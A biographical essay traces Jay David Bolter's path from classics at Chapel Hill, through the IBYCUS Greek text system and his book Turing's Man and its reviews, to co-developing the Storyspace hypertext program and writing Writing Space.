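# J. David Bolter: from classicist to Georgia Tech new media scholar

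## Training in Greek and computer science, and the classics post at Chapel Hill

Jay David Bolter (born 1951) is a scholar of digital media who holds the Wesley Chair of New Media at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Media scholars know him mainly for *Remediation* (1999), a book he wrote with Richard Grusin on how new media borrow from older ones, and historians of electronic literature know him for Storyspace, a program for writing hypertext, or linked units of text that can be read in more than one order. He came to both subjects from ancient Greek. He had a doctorate in classics and a master's degree in computer science, a combination few people had in the 1970s, and he taught in a classics department until 1991. In *Machine Enhanced (Re)minding*, a history of Storyspace based on interviews, Barnet (2012) reports that Bolter remembers being the only student in the class with a computing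 background. The novelist Michael Joyce, his Storyspace collaborator, told Barnet that Bolter "had a seat in both worlds".

In an archived curriculum vitae, Bolter gives these dates for the years before Atlanta:

| Years | Degree, post or fellowship |
|---|---|
| 1973 | BA in Greek, Trinity College, University of Toronto |
| 1977 | PhD in classics, University of North Carolina (UNC) |
| 1978 | MS in computer science, UNC |
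| 1978 | Visiting assistant professor of classics, UNC |
| 1978–79 | Fellow of the German Academic Exchange Service, University of Göttingen |
| 1979–80 | Visiting assistant professor of classics, UNC |
| 1980–87 | Assistant professor of classics, UNC |
| 1982–83 | Visiting fellow in computer science, Yale University, and study fellow of the American Council of Learned Societies |
| 1986–87 | Fellow of the Society for the Humanities, Cornell University |
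| 1987–91 | Associate professor of classics, UNC |
| 1988–91 | Adjunct associate professor of computer science, UNC |

Bolter earned his two graduate degrees a year apart from the same university, so the courses of study probably overlapped. For the next ten years, though, every post he held at Chapel Hill was in classics. The computer science department didn't give him a title until 1988, and that title was secondary. In this period he mostly used computers as a classicist, so his computing work is hard to understand without some idea of what classicists do.

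### Classics as a science: the article on Wolf

Classics, or classical philology, is the study of ancient Greek and Latin language, literature and history, mainly through texts. Ancient literature survives mostly in copies of copies that scribes made by hand over many centuries, so scholars have to establish what an author wrote before explaining it. To do this work, they have produced many critical editions, commentaries, dictionaries and encyclopedias. Crane points out in *Classics and the Computer* that classicists have been building such tools for thousands of years and long ago settled on standard ways of citing most major authors.

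Bolter looked into the origins of this way of working in *Friedrich August Wolf and the Scientific Study of Antiquity* (1980). He signed the article at Chapel Hill in December 1979, soon after his year at Göttingen, where Wolf had enrolled in 1777. Wolf (1759–1824) taught at the University of Halle and coined the word *Altertumswissenschaft*, "the scientific study of antiquity". When Napoleon's invasion closed the university in 1806, Goethe suggested that Wolf use the free time to write. Wolf turned his introductory lectures into a programme for the whole field, in which Bolter finds three tenets.

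Wolf held that the study of the ancients should be a profession. He thought the educated public, with some Latin and perhaps a little Greek from school, lacked the knowledge to judge, so scholars should debate among themselves and then release their results. He published his scientific works in Latin for that reason, and when the critic Herder wrote about Homer in German for general readers, Wolf attacked him in print.

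Wolf also held that the study could be as rigorous as physics or mathematics. Philologists base their proofs on historical judgement and knowledge of the languages rather than equations, but Wolf thought their results equally certain. For him, the purpose of this rigour was to understand human nature through the national character of the Greeks and Romans. Bolter traces this last tenet to Wolf's friend Wilhelm von Humboldt. He adds that Wolf never explains in detail how the method leads to the goal, and that modern classicists would probably accept the first two tenets but hesitate over the third.

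Bolter explains why a scholar of that time wanted these things partly by looking at the universities. Philology served the faculties of law and theology, and when the young Wolf announced that he meant to make a career of it, the Göttingen professor Heyne called the idea foolish because Germany had hardly half a dozen chairs. School reformers in the line of Locke and Rousseau were asking what use Latin was to most children. German scholars of every kind also wanted to match the French.

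Bolter gives most weight to Newton, whose physics had taken over the study of the structure of the universe from philosophy, with a clear method and undeniable proofs. Some philosophers, above all Hume and Kant, responded by examining the foundations of science, to secure a subject that physics could not take over. Hume also tried Newton's method in psychology, as Adam Smith did in economics and Voltaire in history. Bolter argues that Wolf was attempting the same thing in the study of antiquity.

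Because a classicist cannot run experiments on the ancient world, Wolf collected every scrap of evidence, however late or garbled, and preferred questions with a definite answer. Textual criticism, the correction of copyists' errors, suited him best because in principle each question has one right answer, the word the author wrote. His showpiece was his 1795 argument, from the history of the text, that the *Iliad* and *Odyssey* were collections of shorter poems, composed before the Greeks had writing, preserved by memory and edited together in Athens. This result was supposed to be as firm as mathematics, but after German scholars had accepted some form of it for a century, many classicists went back to believing in a single poet for each epic. Bolter allows that Wolf had picked an unusually controversial subject.

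Bolter ends the article by leaving open whether imitating the physical sciences was wise, then or now. He contrasts Wolf with the talented amateurs of the Renaissance and the Enlightenment, who read the classics because the authors still addressed their concerns.

The Wolf article resembles Bolter's later book *Turing's Man* (1984), which describes ages that take a technology as their model for nature and for human beings. In the article, an age takes Newton's physics as its model for knowledge, and a scholar of Greek remakes his subject to fit. It is reasonable to infer from this likeness that the article's argument prepared the book's, though Bolter himself has pointed to a machine when explaining where the book came from.

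### IBYCUS

The machine was IBYCUS, a minicomputer system for editing and searching Greek and Latin texts. To study how an author uses a word, a scholar needs every passage in which it occurs. The older tool for finding these passages was the concordance, an alphabetical list of all the words in a text with the places where each appears. Theodore Brunner founded the Thesaurus Linguae Graecae (TLG), a project at the University of California, Irvine to put ancient Greek literature into machine-readable form. In The Harvard Crimson's *Computers New Tool in Classics Scholarship*, he estimated that scholars used to spend 85 percent of their time procuring information.

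Ordinary computers of the period were badly suited to the job. Crane, who joined a computing project in Harvard's classics department in 1982, describes the obstacles. Standard terminals could not show Greek, so the Harvard group drew the letters on graph paper, programmed the patterns onto chips and fitted the chips into monitors that cost $1,700 each. The standard text editor was built for the English character set. Search programs were also designed for English, which has few endings, whereas a single Greek verb can have a thousand forms and its accent moves from one form to another. For example, the stem *pemp-* is accented in *pémpeis*, "you send", but not in *épempon*, "I was sending", so a search for the accented stem misses forms like the second. Scholars also need the book, chapter and line of each result, but a general search program returned only the matching line.

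David W. Packard had met these problems a decade earlier. The son of a founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, he earned a doctorate in classics (Los Angeles Times, 1991) and published a computer-made concordance to the Roman historian Livy in 1968. According to Minerva Classics' *Report on the American Philological Association's 1969 Summer Institute in Computer Applications*, he was already developing IBYCUS that summer. According to Barnet, the computing research Packard led in the Chapel Hill classics department began in 1975.

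Packard started with a Hewlett-Packard minicomputer, a machine small enough for a single department to own, and replaced nearly all its software. He wrote an operating system, a programming language and an editor that could handle both Greek and English. He also changed the microcode, the lowest layer of instructions in the processor, to make text searching faster. *The Ibycus mainframe* (opoudjis, 2009) describes the copy at the TLG, which opoudjis helped decommission in 1999, as a customised HP 1000 in its own temperature-controlled room, with editors and spelling checkers written in assembly language.

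The altered microcode mattered because IBYCUS read through the texts from beginning to end for each search, and the machine had to be fast at that one operation. An index, a list prepared in advance of where each word occurs, makes searching quick but takes up disk space. Harvard's index took up half as much space as the texts themselves. Disks were very expensive (in 1982 Harvard paid $34,000 for one that held 660 megabytes), so Packard did without an index. Crane's group matched the speed of IBYCUS only on more expensive computers, after rewriting the core of their search program in assembly language.

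Crane had argued for the rival approach, which built on the general-purpose Unix operating system, and Unix outlasted IBYCUS. This lends some weight to his tribute to Packard, in which he writes that without IBYCUS, few classics departments could have justified using computers at all in the 1970s or early 1980s.

Bolter came to IBYCUS as a student. He told Barnet that he worked on it as Packard's assistant for a couple of years, and that when Packard left the university, the computer stayed and Bolter was responsible for running it for a few more years. The date of the handover is uncertain. Time's *In Hanover*, a report from a conference on computers and the humanities at Dartmouth, describes Packard as based in Los Angeles and mentions that he demonstrated a Greek program there. The catalogue entry for a paper by Viré dates the conference to August 1979. Packard had probably left Chapel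 Hill by then, so Bolter probably took charge around the time he returned from Göttingen. Graver (2018), a user from those years who left Chapel Hill in 1983, remembers in *Back in the day* searching the Greek and Latin texts that Packard had supplied.

Barnet calls IBYCUS the first "fully integrated desktop package" for classical texts, but this description fits a later product. The Centre for Computing History's *Ibycus Scholarly Computer* applies it to a small machine from a company that Packard and William Johnson founded in 1985. Bolter looked after the earlier minicomputer.

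Bolter called the work his first important application of computing to the humanities. He told Barnet in 2011 that this was when "I started thinking about the impact of the computer as a technology", and that this thinking led to *Turing's Man*. He was recalling events from some thirty years earlier and may have made the story neater than it was, but the order of his publications supports his account. The earliest paper on computing in his CV, from 1982, is about the Chapel Hill machine, and more general essays on artificial intelligence follow in 1983 and 1984.

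IBYCUS itself could also have prompted such thoughts. It processed Homer and Cicero at a time when most university computers handled calculations and administrative records. It also suited Wolf's programme well, since it could go through every line of the evidence. If the dates above are right, Bolter was running it in the same months that he asked in print whether classicists had been wise to model their field on physics.

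### Concordance, bibliography and committees

Bolter's other computing work for classicists was less inventive and more routine for the discipline. In 1984 he and Philip Stadter published *A Concordance to Arrian* on ten microfiche, which are sheets of film holding miniature page images. Arrian was a Greek author of the second century AD whose history is one of the main sources for Alexander the Great. Stadter taught in the same department as Bolter, and UNC Classics' *About the Department* lists him among the scholars who drew graduate students to Chapel Hill from around the country. A concordance is in effect a search for every word in a text, run in advance and published. IBYCUS was making that unnecessary for anyone who had access to it, but in 1984 most classicists had no such machine.

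"A Greek and Latin Computer at Chapel Hill", a five-page paper published in 1982, presented the local system to colleagues abroad in the journal of an international organisation for the study of ancient languages by computer.

Bolter also worked on *L'Année philologique*, the annual bibliography of classical scholarship. It aims to cover everything that scholars publish on the ancient world, from literature and law to science, according to Duke Classical Studies' page on the bibliography. An American office, which opened at Chapel Hill in 1965, handles the English-speaking countries. *Inside L'Annee Philologique (Chapel Hill)* (Mueller, 1994) describes it as one of three main offices, with Paris and Heidelberg. In his CV, Bolter credits "Bolter's office" with about 20 percent of the entries in volume 54, published in 1985. However, William West was the director from 1974 to 1987, according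 to UNC Classics' page on the bibliography, so Bolter was contributing as part of a team. Each year the staff collected and summarised books and articles, adding to the kind of cumulative knowledge that Wolf had wanted.

From 1981 to 1983 Bolter sat on the computer applications committee of the American Philological Association, the professional body for classicists in the United States. Classicists were then choosing between computing systems. At the association's convention in Cincinnati in December 1983, Packard made the case for IBYCUS and Crane's group made the case for Unix before a crowded room. Crane remembers Packard opening by saying that software and systems are ephemeral but well-made texts last. Bolter's next program, Glossa, attached notes to the words of a text. He described it in print in 1986, and it was one of the forerunners of Storyspace. He served on the association's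 database committee from 1989 to 1991 and remained a member of the association until 1998, seven years after he left his classics post.

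## How Bolter came to write Turing's Man

### A year at Yale

Bolter spent the 1982–83 academic year at Yale as a visiting fellow in computer science. According to Barnet, he was part of the Yale Artificial Intelligence Project, Roger Schank's group. Schank had a doctorate in linguistics and became the project's director in 1981, according to McGill University's *Roger Schank*. Schank's book *Dynamic Memory* appeared in 1982, the year Bolter arrived.

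Schank thought that people make sense of a new event by recalling similar ones, which he called "reminding". Researchers who wanted a program to do the same had to decide what makes two experiences alike and which labels a mind would file them under. They also had to allow for change, because people rebuild a memory each time they recall it and connect it to others in new ways, while a library rearranges its holdings rarely and with difficulty.

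Bolter told Barnet that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers of the time worked with "interlinked structures, nets of ideas". In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Bolter (1984) explains how a programmer might build one. The programmer writes "shopping" in a circle on paper and connects it by lines to surrounding circles for food, clothing and cars. Shopping for food breaks down into driving to the store, getting a basket and loading it with vegetables, and driving breaks down into smaller steps. People also drive to the clothing store, so lines from several kinds of shopping meet at the circle for driving. A person's memories of particular trips get their own circles.

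The programmer then copies the drawing into the machine, where each circle becomes a string of bits and each line becomes a pointer, which gives the location of another string. Each circle holds only a label, so all the meaning lies in the connections, which a program follows to work out, for example, what a person can buy in a grocery store.

Barnet credits Bolter with the remark that the AI community "didn't see this as writing, they saw it as thinking". She cites her interview with Michael Joyce, so the wording may be Joyce's, but the idea fits Bolter's example. The programmer in that example is certainly writing, because he puts words on paper and draws lines between them.

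Bolter traced *Turing's Man* to his years with IBYCUS, so the book did not begin with his Yale fellowship. The fellowship came just before publication, however, and he was probably finishing the manuscript at Yale or soon afterwards, since the first reviews came out in March 1984.

### Spindle, clock, steam engine, computer

*Turing's Man* (Bolter, 1984) starts from the idea of a defining technology, which an age uses as its metaphor or model for nature and for human beings. Bolter writes that such a technology "develops links, metaphorical or otherwise, with a culture's science, philosophy, or literature" (quoted in Lehmann-Haupt, 1984, *Western Culture in the Computer Age*, New York Times).

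For ancient Greece, Bolter chose the drop spindle, a hand tool for twisting yarn into thread, along with the potter's wheel. Knox (2004) lists some of his evidence in notes on the opening chapters. Plato ends the *Republic* with the myth of Er, a soldier who comes back from the dead and describes the heavens turning on a great spindle. Aristotle often explained things by comparing them to the work of craftsmen.

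The weight-driven clock came next in western Europe. It divided time into uniform units that people could count, which Bolter connects with the astronomy of Copernicus and Kepler. Descartes and Leibniz compared animal and human bodies to clockwork. After the steam engine arrived, people began to picture the body as an engine that burns fuel to produce power. Bolter associates the steam engine with an obsession with dominating nature, which did great harm to workers and the environment. He calls the outlook of this period Faustian, after the scholar of legend who trades his soul for knowledge and power.

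To explain the computer, Bolter goes back to Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician who described an imaginary computing machine in 1936. Bolter presents the machine as a game, which the philosopher A. J. Ayer retells in *Let Us Calculate* (1984), his review for The New York Review of Books. The machine has a tape of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or a blank. A marker points to one cell, and the machine is in one of two states. At each move, a rule determines which symbol to write, whether the marker goes left or right, and which state comes next. Play continues until a rule ends it. With more rules and more data, the same procedure can compute the thrust needed to put a spacecraft into orbit. Bolter writes that processing information in this sense means only replacing separate symbols one by one according to a finite set of rules, in a passage that Streven's *Het tijdperk van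 de computer* gives in Dutch.

Bolter regards the computer as an outgrowth of both the clock and the steam engine, but argues that people who work with it return in some ways to Greek habits of mind, such as accepting limits. A computer has a finite memory and cannot handle infinity, so programmers get used to working in a bounded world. Greek philosophers also distrusted the infinite. The Dutch review *Alles veilig* adds that users who are always aware of what the machine cannot do may come to see the world as having no room for endless growth, and may treat any solution as one of several that others will replace.

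Bolter also finds a Greek attitude to knowledge in programming. A programmer analyses a problem in order to act, whereas Faustian man analysed it to understand it fully. In his account, knowledge becomes "a process, a skill", like spinning or throwing a pot. To know something, a person or computer must be able to give the right answer when asked.

Turing's man is Bolter's name for people who see themselves as information processors and nature as information to be processed. He thought anyone could become one by working closely with computers for a long time and starting to think and speak in their terms. He was less interested in whether a computer could be made to think like a human than in "whether humans can and will take on the qualities of digital computers", a line quoted in documenta's *Turing's Man*. Bolter wrote as an outsider, counting himself among the last generation with the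 older European mentality, whose ideals he thought were fading fast.

### Electronic memory and the art of memory

Bolter's classical training is easiest to see in the chapter on electronic memory, where he writes that computer memory is "associative rather than linear" because it lets people follow networks of association in their data, as human memory does. He adds that the oral culture of Greece and Rome particularly appreciated that human memory works this way.

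He had in mind the art of memory, a technique for speaking without notes. Cicero credits it to the poet Simonides, who could identify the dead after a roof fell in on a banquet because he remembered where each guest had been sitting. According to McGill University's *The Art of Memory*, an orator invented a bizarre, and therefore memorable, image for each part of a speech and linked it to a column, statue or frieze in the hall where he was going to talk. During the speech he looked round the hall, and each place reminded him of the part he had linked to it.

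This gave Bolter an example that a computer scientist was unlikely to have at hand. Orators had linked ideas to places as a deliberate technique, and nobody needed to believe that the hall was a model of the speaker's mind. With that example, it is easy to see the AI researchers' nets as something people compose. Bolter also carried the spatial character of the ancient art into the design of Storyspace.

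The parallel is looser than Bolter's wording implies, however. *The art of memory and the art of page layout in the middle ages* points out that classical teachers required a rigid order of places with a definite beginning. An orator's fixed route through the hall was closer to a list than to the shopping network, where lines cross and a program can reach "driving" from several directions.

### Artificial intelligence as an old project

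Bolter thought memory might be the key to artificial intelligence, but he was sceptical of the project as a whole. In *Turing's Man* he treats it as the latest attempt to make a human being "by other than the ordinary reproductive means". Earlier examples include the Greek myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor whose statue came to life, and the automata of the age of clockwork.

In the *Daedalus* essay he describes some of these machines. Clockmakers were adding moving figures to their clocks in the thirteenth century, and falling water drove mechanical nymphs and shepherds in European gardens. In the eighteenth century Jaquet-Droz built a boy that wrote with pen and ink, and Vaucanson built a duck that quacked and ate. AI programmers would call these trivial, since the boy could only repeat a message or two. Bolter grants that the computer is far more flexible, but he still compares the programmers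 to the toymakers because both showed what the technology of their day could do and made it into a picture of human nature.

The programmers wanted to be scientists, but Bolter gives a reason to doubt that they were. A physicist's model is a set of equations. He can explore them with pencil and paper, and may then fail to fit them into a computer. An AI researcher cannot fail in this way, because he accepts only a step-by-step procedure on digital information as an explanation of the mind. The computer is part of his theory from the start. Bolter therefore speaks of a technological metaphor rather than a scientific model.

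Bolter also discusses the philosopher John Searle's case against AI. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules by hand. The person gives good answers without understanding them, so Searle concludes that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either. Bolter thinks Searle is right by the standards of analytic philosophy. But he expects the argument to have little effect on programmers, who routinely run simulations of traffic or air pollution and judge them by results. He suggests the programmers may win simply by refusing to debate on the philosophers' terms.

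The flatness of the resulting picture of the mind struck Bolter most. In every AI program "the mind is a graph", and anything hidden or unspoken is left out. Freud had looked for buried causes and thought the search could never end, whereas an AI programmer reaches the deepest level almost at once. Bolter concludes that the specialists have "gone too far". He sees the computer as an imperfect mirror that enlarges the human abilities resembling information processing and shrinks the others.

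In the essay, Bolter doubted that any machine would pass Turing's test by 2000. Turing had predicted in 1950 that by then a machine would often pass for a human in five minutes of typed conversation. Bolter also expected it to be a long time before a home computer could reliably summarise the New York Times, which took about four decades. He predicted that AI would grow in importance as a way of looking at the mind, whether or not the programs succeeded. Eventually, he thought, a newer technology would supply new metaphors, and essays like his own would seem quaint.

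### Neither Goethe nor Hitler

Reviewers noticed the political prediction in *Turing's Man*. The book came out in 1984, the year in which Orwell's novel is set, when many people feared that computers would serve a dictatorship. Bolter thought the computer age might produce nobody capable of great good or great evil, because it lacks intensity. Turing's man talks of "options" where Faustian man talked of "destiny", and he takes himself and his world less seriously. An age without a Michelangelo or a Goethe is perhaps also less likely to produce a Hitler or a Napoleon, since the totalitarian leaders depended on a Faustian commitment of will. Bolter expected Turing's man to lean towards anarchy, if anything.

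Lehmann-Haupt wondered whether this was whistling past the graveyard, though he also found "a homely sense" in it. The argument addresses only the kind of person who seizes power. The rulers in Orwell's novel also depend on surveillance machines, which officials with no sense of destiny could operate.

### The reviews

Lehmann-Haupt admired the book most for bridging the gap between the sciences and the humanities. He found the computer far less mysterious after reading it, and he thought Bolter explained Turing's test much better than Andrew Hodges had in his recent biography of Turing. But he complained that Bolter's conclusions eventually became predictable, because the chapters on space, time, memory, logic and language each present the computer as the completion of Western technology and a return to Greece.

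Ayer was warmer still, calling *Turing's Man* "the most illuminating book that has yet come my way" on artificial intelligence. (Barnet credits this praise to the New York Times, but it is the opening sentence of Ayer's review.) He found it very convincing that Plato and Aristotle owed their idea of form imposed on matter to weaving and pottery. He gave less weight than Bolter to the computer's being finite, because the brain also has a finite number of cells. He thought the lack of an adequate formal theory of inductive reasoning, which draws general conclusions from particular cases, was a greater obstacle.

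Ayer also objected that Bolter sometimes writes as if people had already turned into Turing machines, when many plainly had not. Ayer was prepared to treat a machine as a person if it ever behaved enough like one, and he believed that Bolter had no hesitation about doing so. But in the *Daedalus* essay, Bolter dismisses the question of whether computers can really think as sterile and asks only where the comparison between people and computers holds and where it fails, which suggests that Ayer misread him.

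The physicist John Ziman reviewed the British edition for the London Review of Books in *A Billion Years a Week* (1985). Bolter had argued that a computer program is discrete, finite and isolated, while the world is continuous, infinite and connected. Ziman replies that every scientific theory differs from the world in this way, because scientists always select a few features and draw boundaries. He argues that a researcher who runs a simulation is doing what Newton did with calculus and long arithmetic.

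Ziman agrees that simulations are superficial in one respect. A program can forecast the weather map two days ahead, but it will not report that a front has moved in from the Atlantic unless people, who can recognise a front, have specified what it should look for. He concludes that the computer is a tool, and that young people who use it for recall and calculation may be freer than earlier generations to exercise their imagination.

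### Lasch and reform from within

The historian Christopher Lasch was the most hostile of these critics. In *Chip of Fools*, a New Republic review of Sherry Turkle's *The Second Self*, he digresses to attack Bolter for describing workers' resistance to the industrial revolution as an attempt to "postpone the inevitable". Lasch argues that the new machines were not inevitable. He says industrialists chose them because they gave owners more power over the work force, and the machines triumphed because the workers lost.

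Bolter argued that since nobody can stop the computer, people who dislike the outlook of Turing's man should get over their fear of the computer and use it, and so reform the computer age "from within". According to *Alles veilig*, he wanted humanists to improve their own fields first, for example by building historical databases. Their work would then show the specialists other ways to think about the machine.

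Lasch answers that engineers had tried to reform industrial technology from within and had learned that even the people who design machines have little say in how they are used. Programming was likewise changing from a craft into a kind of assembly line. He also rejects the claim that computers teach a sense of limits. Edward Fredkin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology admitted how limited the human mind is, and hoped for machines that would take over the burden of running things. Lasch sees conservation as a political matter, and Bolter has no interest in politics.

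The Fredkin example damages Bolter's argument, because Fredkin is the sort of person Bolter meant by Turing's man, and his awareness of human limits had not made him modest about machines. Lasch's case against reform is harder to judge, since he and Bolter had different settings in mind. Bolter's years with IBYCUS had given him good reason to believe that humanists could adapt the technology to their purposes, but his experience in a classics department doesn't show that factory workers or voters could do the same.

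*Alles veilig* raises the difficulty that, if technology shapes thought as strongly as Bolter claims, humanists who take up the computer may turn into Turing's men before they have reformed anyone. Bolter could reply that he never gave technology sole control. In the *Daedalus* essay, he lists social conventions, poets and philosophers, as well as machines, as influences on how people see the mind. But in a 2016 interview about the decline of deep reading, *From writing space to designing mirrors*, he still described his view as "more fatalistic or more accepting of the inevitability of certain kinds of cultural change".

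## Storyspace and Writing Space: hypertext as a way of writing

Bolter had told humanists to take up the computer and change it from within, and he was doing so himself before *Turing's Man* came out. In 1983 Natalie Dehn, a member of Schank's group at Yale who worked on programs that make up stories, introduced him to Michael Joyce. Joyce, a novelist who taught at Jackson Community College in Michigan, wanted software that didn't exist. His computer let him move a paragraph from page 265 to page 7, but he wanted to go on moving things "almost endlessly", so that a novel would change each time a reader came back to it.

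Bolter and Joyce started work that September and talked by phone every day, according to Barnet. Joyce told her he was drawn to Bolter's interest in how the Homeric narrator adjusted his stories. Bolter had written about Wolf's theory that the Homeric poems were not originally written down, so he already knew the idea of a story without a fixed text.

### From Glossa to Storyspace

Bolter brought a program called Glossa to these conversations. A classical commentary gives notes on particular words of an ancient text, and Glossa did the same on an IBM PC. The reader selected a word with the cursor to see its note. In his curriculum vitae, Bolter lists a 1986 article that presents Glossa as an aid to studying foreign-language texts.

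Glossa's notes all depended on one main text, whereas Joyce wanted pieces of story that could lead to one another. He explained his ideas in a handwritten mix of prose, symbols and logical notation, and Bolter tried them out in code and sent back the results. Their first joint program, TALETELLER, could link pieces of text but did not show the structure visually.

Bolter and Joyce moved to the Apple Macintosh for TALETELLER 2. They liked how the Macintosh nested documents inside folders but found the system clumsy, because a folder could not hold text of its own. In their program, each unit could be a document, a container for other units, or both.

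They renamed the program Storyspace in 1985 and won a grant from the Markle Foundation to develop it. *The Eastgate School of “Serious” Hypertext* (2017), a history of the program and the fiction written with it, reports that their pitch stressed business uses and branching stories like Choose Your Own Adventure. The grant also paid for other programmers. They had a working prototype by the end of the year, and Joyce began using it with his students in 1986, according to The NEXT's *Rebooting Electronic Literature, Volume 3 Chapter 2*.

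In their 1986 report to the foundation, Joyce wrote that they might be among the very few software developers who did not claim to be doing artificial intelligence. But Storyspace has much in common with the nets of ideas Bolter had seen at Yale.

### Units, links and guard fields

Bolter wrote the program in Pascal, a programming language in which linked lists are a basic tool. Each item in a linked list holds some content and a pointer to the next item, so a programmer can reorder the list by changing the pointers without moving the items. If an item has several pointers, the list becomes a network, like the shopping diagram in Bolter's *Daedalus* essay. In Storyspace, each unit of the network could hold up to about 30,000 characters of prose instead of a label.

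Bolter called these units writing spaces. The writer creates one as a rectangle on a map, names it and attaches text. Putting one rectangle inside another makes a hierarchy, and drawing a line between two makes a link. The Electronic Labyrinth's *Storyspace* describes two other views of the material: an outline of the names and a chart that runs across the screen. A writer can therefore arrange ideas in places, as ancient orators did, but give the reader several routes through them.

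A guard field is a condition attached to a link. The program records which units the reader has visited and keeps the link closed until the condition is met. Take a story with three units. In Kitchen, a woman tells her brother that she has heard nothing from their father. Letter is a letter to her from the father, dated the week before. In Quarrel, the brother accuses her of lying. The writer makes three links and ranks the link to Quarrel above the link to Letter:

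| Link | Guard field |
|---|---|
| Kitchen to Quarrel | "Letter" |
| Kitchen to Letter | none |
| Letter to Kitchen | none |

The reader starts in Kitchen and presses the Return key, which makes the program follow the highest-ranked link that is open. The link to Quarrel is closed because the reader hasn't seen Letter, so the program goes to Letter. Return then leads back to Kitchen. The text there is the same, but the reader now knows that the woman is lying. When the reader presses Return again, the program goes to Quarrel because the reader has now seen Letter. Without the guard field, the program would always follow the link to Quarrel, and the reader would never reach Letter. If the writer ranked Letter first, the reader would go back and forth between Kitchen and Letter for ever.

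Mark Bernstein, who took over the program in 1990, gives a more complicated condition in *Storyspace 3*. `("A" & (!"B")) | Anne` opens a link if the reader has visited unit A but not unit B, or has clicked on the word "Anne". Bernstein found that he could teach the rest of Storyspace in one class but needed a second for guard fields. An editor can see the condition on a link without knowing why the author put it there, and a large work may have thousands of links.

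Joyce made heavy use of guard fields in *afternoon, a story*, the first well-known hypertext novel. Its narrator, Peter, thinks he may have seen his son die in a car crash that morning. A unit called "white afternoon" reveals that Peter may have caused the death. The critic J. Yellowlees Douglas, who wrote her dissertation on the work, found that a series of guard fields keeps this unit closed until the reader has visited 57 other places. The first Eastgate edition, published in 1990, had 539 units and 950 links, according to the Electronic Literature Lab's *An Afternoon with Afternoon*. Visiting 57 places is therefore equivalent to reading about a tenth of the work. Joyce revised the links between editions, so Douglas's figure may not hold for all of them.

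For Douglas, "white afternoon" completed the story. *The Eastgate School of “Serious” Hypertext* describes clicking through the work "feverishly", finding no resolution beyond the hint of Peter's guilt, and being bored. These reactions are compatible because a guard field can make a reader wait for a discovery, but whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the prose.

### From the conference to Eastgate

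Joyce began *afternoon* in March 1987 because his friend Howard Becker, a sociologist, had told him that people would need a good example before they could see what Storyspace was for. Joyce finished in time for Hypertext '87, a conference that the Association for Computing Machinery held at Chapel Hill that November. He and Bolter gave a paper on Storyspace, sat at a rickety table outside the main sessions, and handed out about 50 copies of *afternoon* on floppy disk.

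In 1988 they founded a company with John B. Smith, a computer scientist at Chapel Hill, and named it Riverrun, after the first word of James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. Brøderbund, the publisher of the Carmen Sandiego games, lent them equipment and expertise but withdrew in February 1989. The literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum, who read the correspondence, attributes the decision to a weakening software market and to confusion about what the tool did and who would use it. The confusion is understandable, since the makers had pitched the program for business but were demonstrating it with an experimental novel.

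Bernstein's company, Eastgate Systems, signed a licence for Storyspace on 17 December 1990. Joyce remembers refusing to let Eastgate publish *afternoon* unless it took the program too, while Bernstein remembers asking for *afternoon* and being surprised that Storyspace was available.

### Who did what

Bolter's CV lists Smith, Joyce and Bernstein as co-developers of Storyspace and puts "Bolter's contribution" at 50 percent. He doesn't say what the figure measures, and the work is hard to divide. For example, guard fields were Joyce's idea, and he pressed for them from the beginning. Bolter added a condition field to each link's data and had the program check it against what the reader had already done. He told Barnet this was a simple matter of programming and credited Joyce with the idea.

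Smith's part is less clear. Bolter and Joyce have always named him as a co-author, but he told Barnet that he developed neither TALETELLER nor Storyspace. He thought he had contributed intellectually, through Textlab, a research group he directed. Its members were three computer scientists (including Smith), the cognitive scientist Marcy Lansman, and Bolter. They met weekly to discuss how a computer might represent writing and thinking.

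Textlab's main project was the Writing Environment (WE), a program for professionals who wrote reports and other documents. The user put ideas into separate units, grouped them on the screen and linked them into a network. The user then arranged the units in a tree, and the program printed them in order as an ordinary document. Readers of a WE document never saw the network, whereas readers of a Storyspace text moved through it.

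Bolter co-wrote the 1986 paper on WE. Smith remembers him deciding to build a separate system because he preferred the Macintosh and was interested in literature. Bolter and Joyce were already working on TALETELLER when Bolter joined the group in 1985, so the decision Smith remembers can explain only the later stages of Storyspace. Bolter also used Storyspace much as Smith's users would have used WE. Christopher's *Jay David Bolter* quotes him as saying, in an interview from around 2000, that he had written or revised three of his own books in the program.

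Kirschenbaum argues that Storyspace is based largely on a hierarchy, which he traces to the tree structures of text adventure games such as *Adventure*, where the player explores a world by typing commands. The 1986 report mentions such games as an influence, alongside the novels of Sterne and James Joyce, Cortázar's *Hopscotch* and jazz. Becker had also supplied Michael Joyce with pirated adventure games. But when Barnet put Kirschenbaum's idea to the makers, Bolter said the games were only part of the "zeitgeist", and Joyce insisted that they had been trying to avoid hierarchy. Barnet thinks the tree structure more likely came from Pascal's linked lists.

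Kirschenbaum seems to be right about the hierarchy, since Joyce's report describes the map as a small picture of "the hierarchical tree". Kirschenbaum's explanation of where the hierarchy came from is weaker. So is Barnet's, because pointers can form a chain, a tree or a network equally well. Macintosh folders, which Bolter himself named, are a more direct source for the units inside units.

Guard fields look more like something from a game, where a player may need a key to pass a door. Bernstein points out that the player's choices in adventure games usually change what happens, while the reader's choices in hypertext fiction more often change how the reader learns about it. In the example above, the woman has lied whether or not the reader ever finds the letter.

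### Writing Space

Bolter set out his theory of this kind of writing in *Writing Space: The Computer, Hypertext, and the History of Writing* (1991). Burdick (1996), in *Reading Writing Space*, finds two premises in it. The first is that writing is a technology for making meaning by arranging signs, and the second is that its materials and techniques determine what people can write and how a culture uses and values the result. The second premise applies the approach of *Turing's Man* to texts.

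Bolter's history of writing runs from clay and wax to the computer screen, with the papyrus roll, the codex and the printed book as the main stages in between. A reader has to wind through a roll to find a passage, but can open a codex, which is made of bound pages, at any point. Printing produces identical copies, so a page number in an index is right for all of them. Each new format made it easier to find a particular passage, but the text still had a single fixed order, and Bolter thought the computer would remove that restriction. He considered this change more important than the printing press and compared it to the invention of the phonetic alphabet. He made this very large claim when only a handful of hypertexts were available to read.

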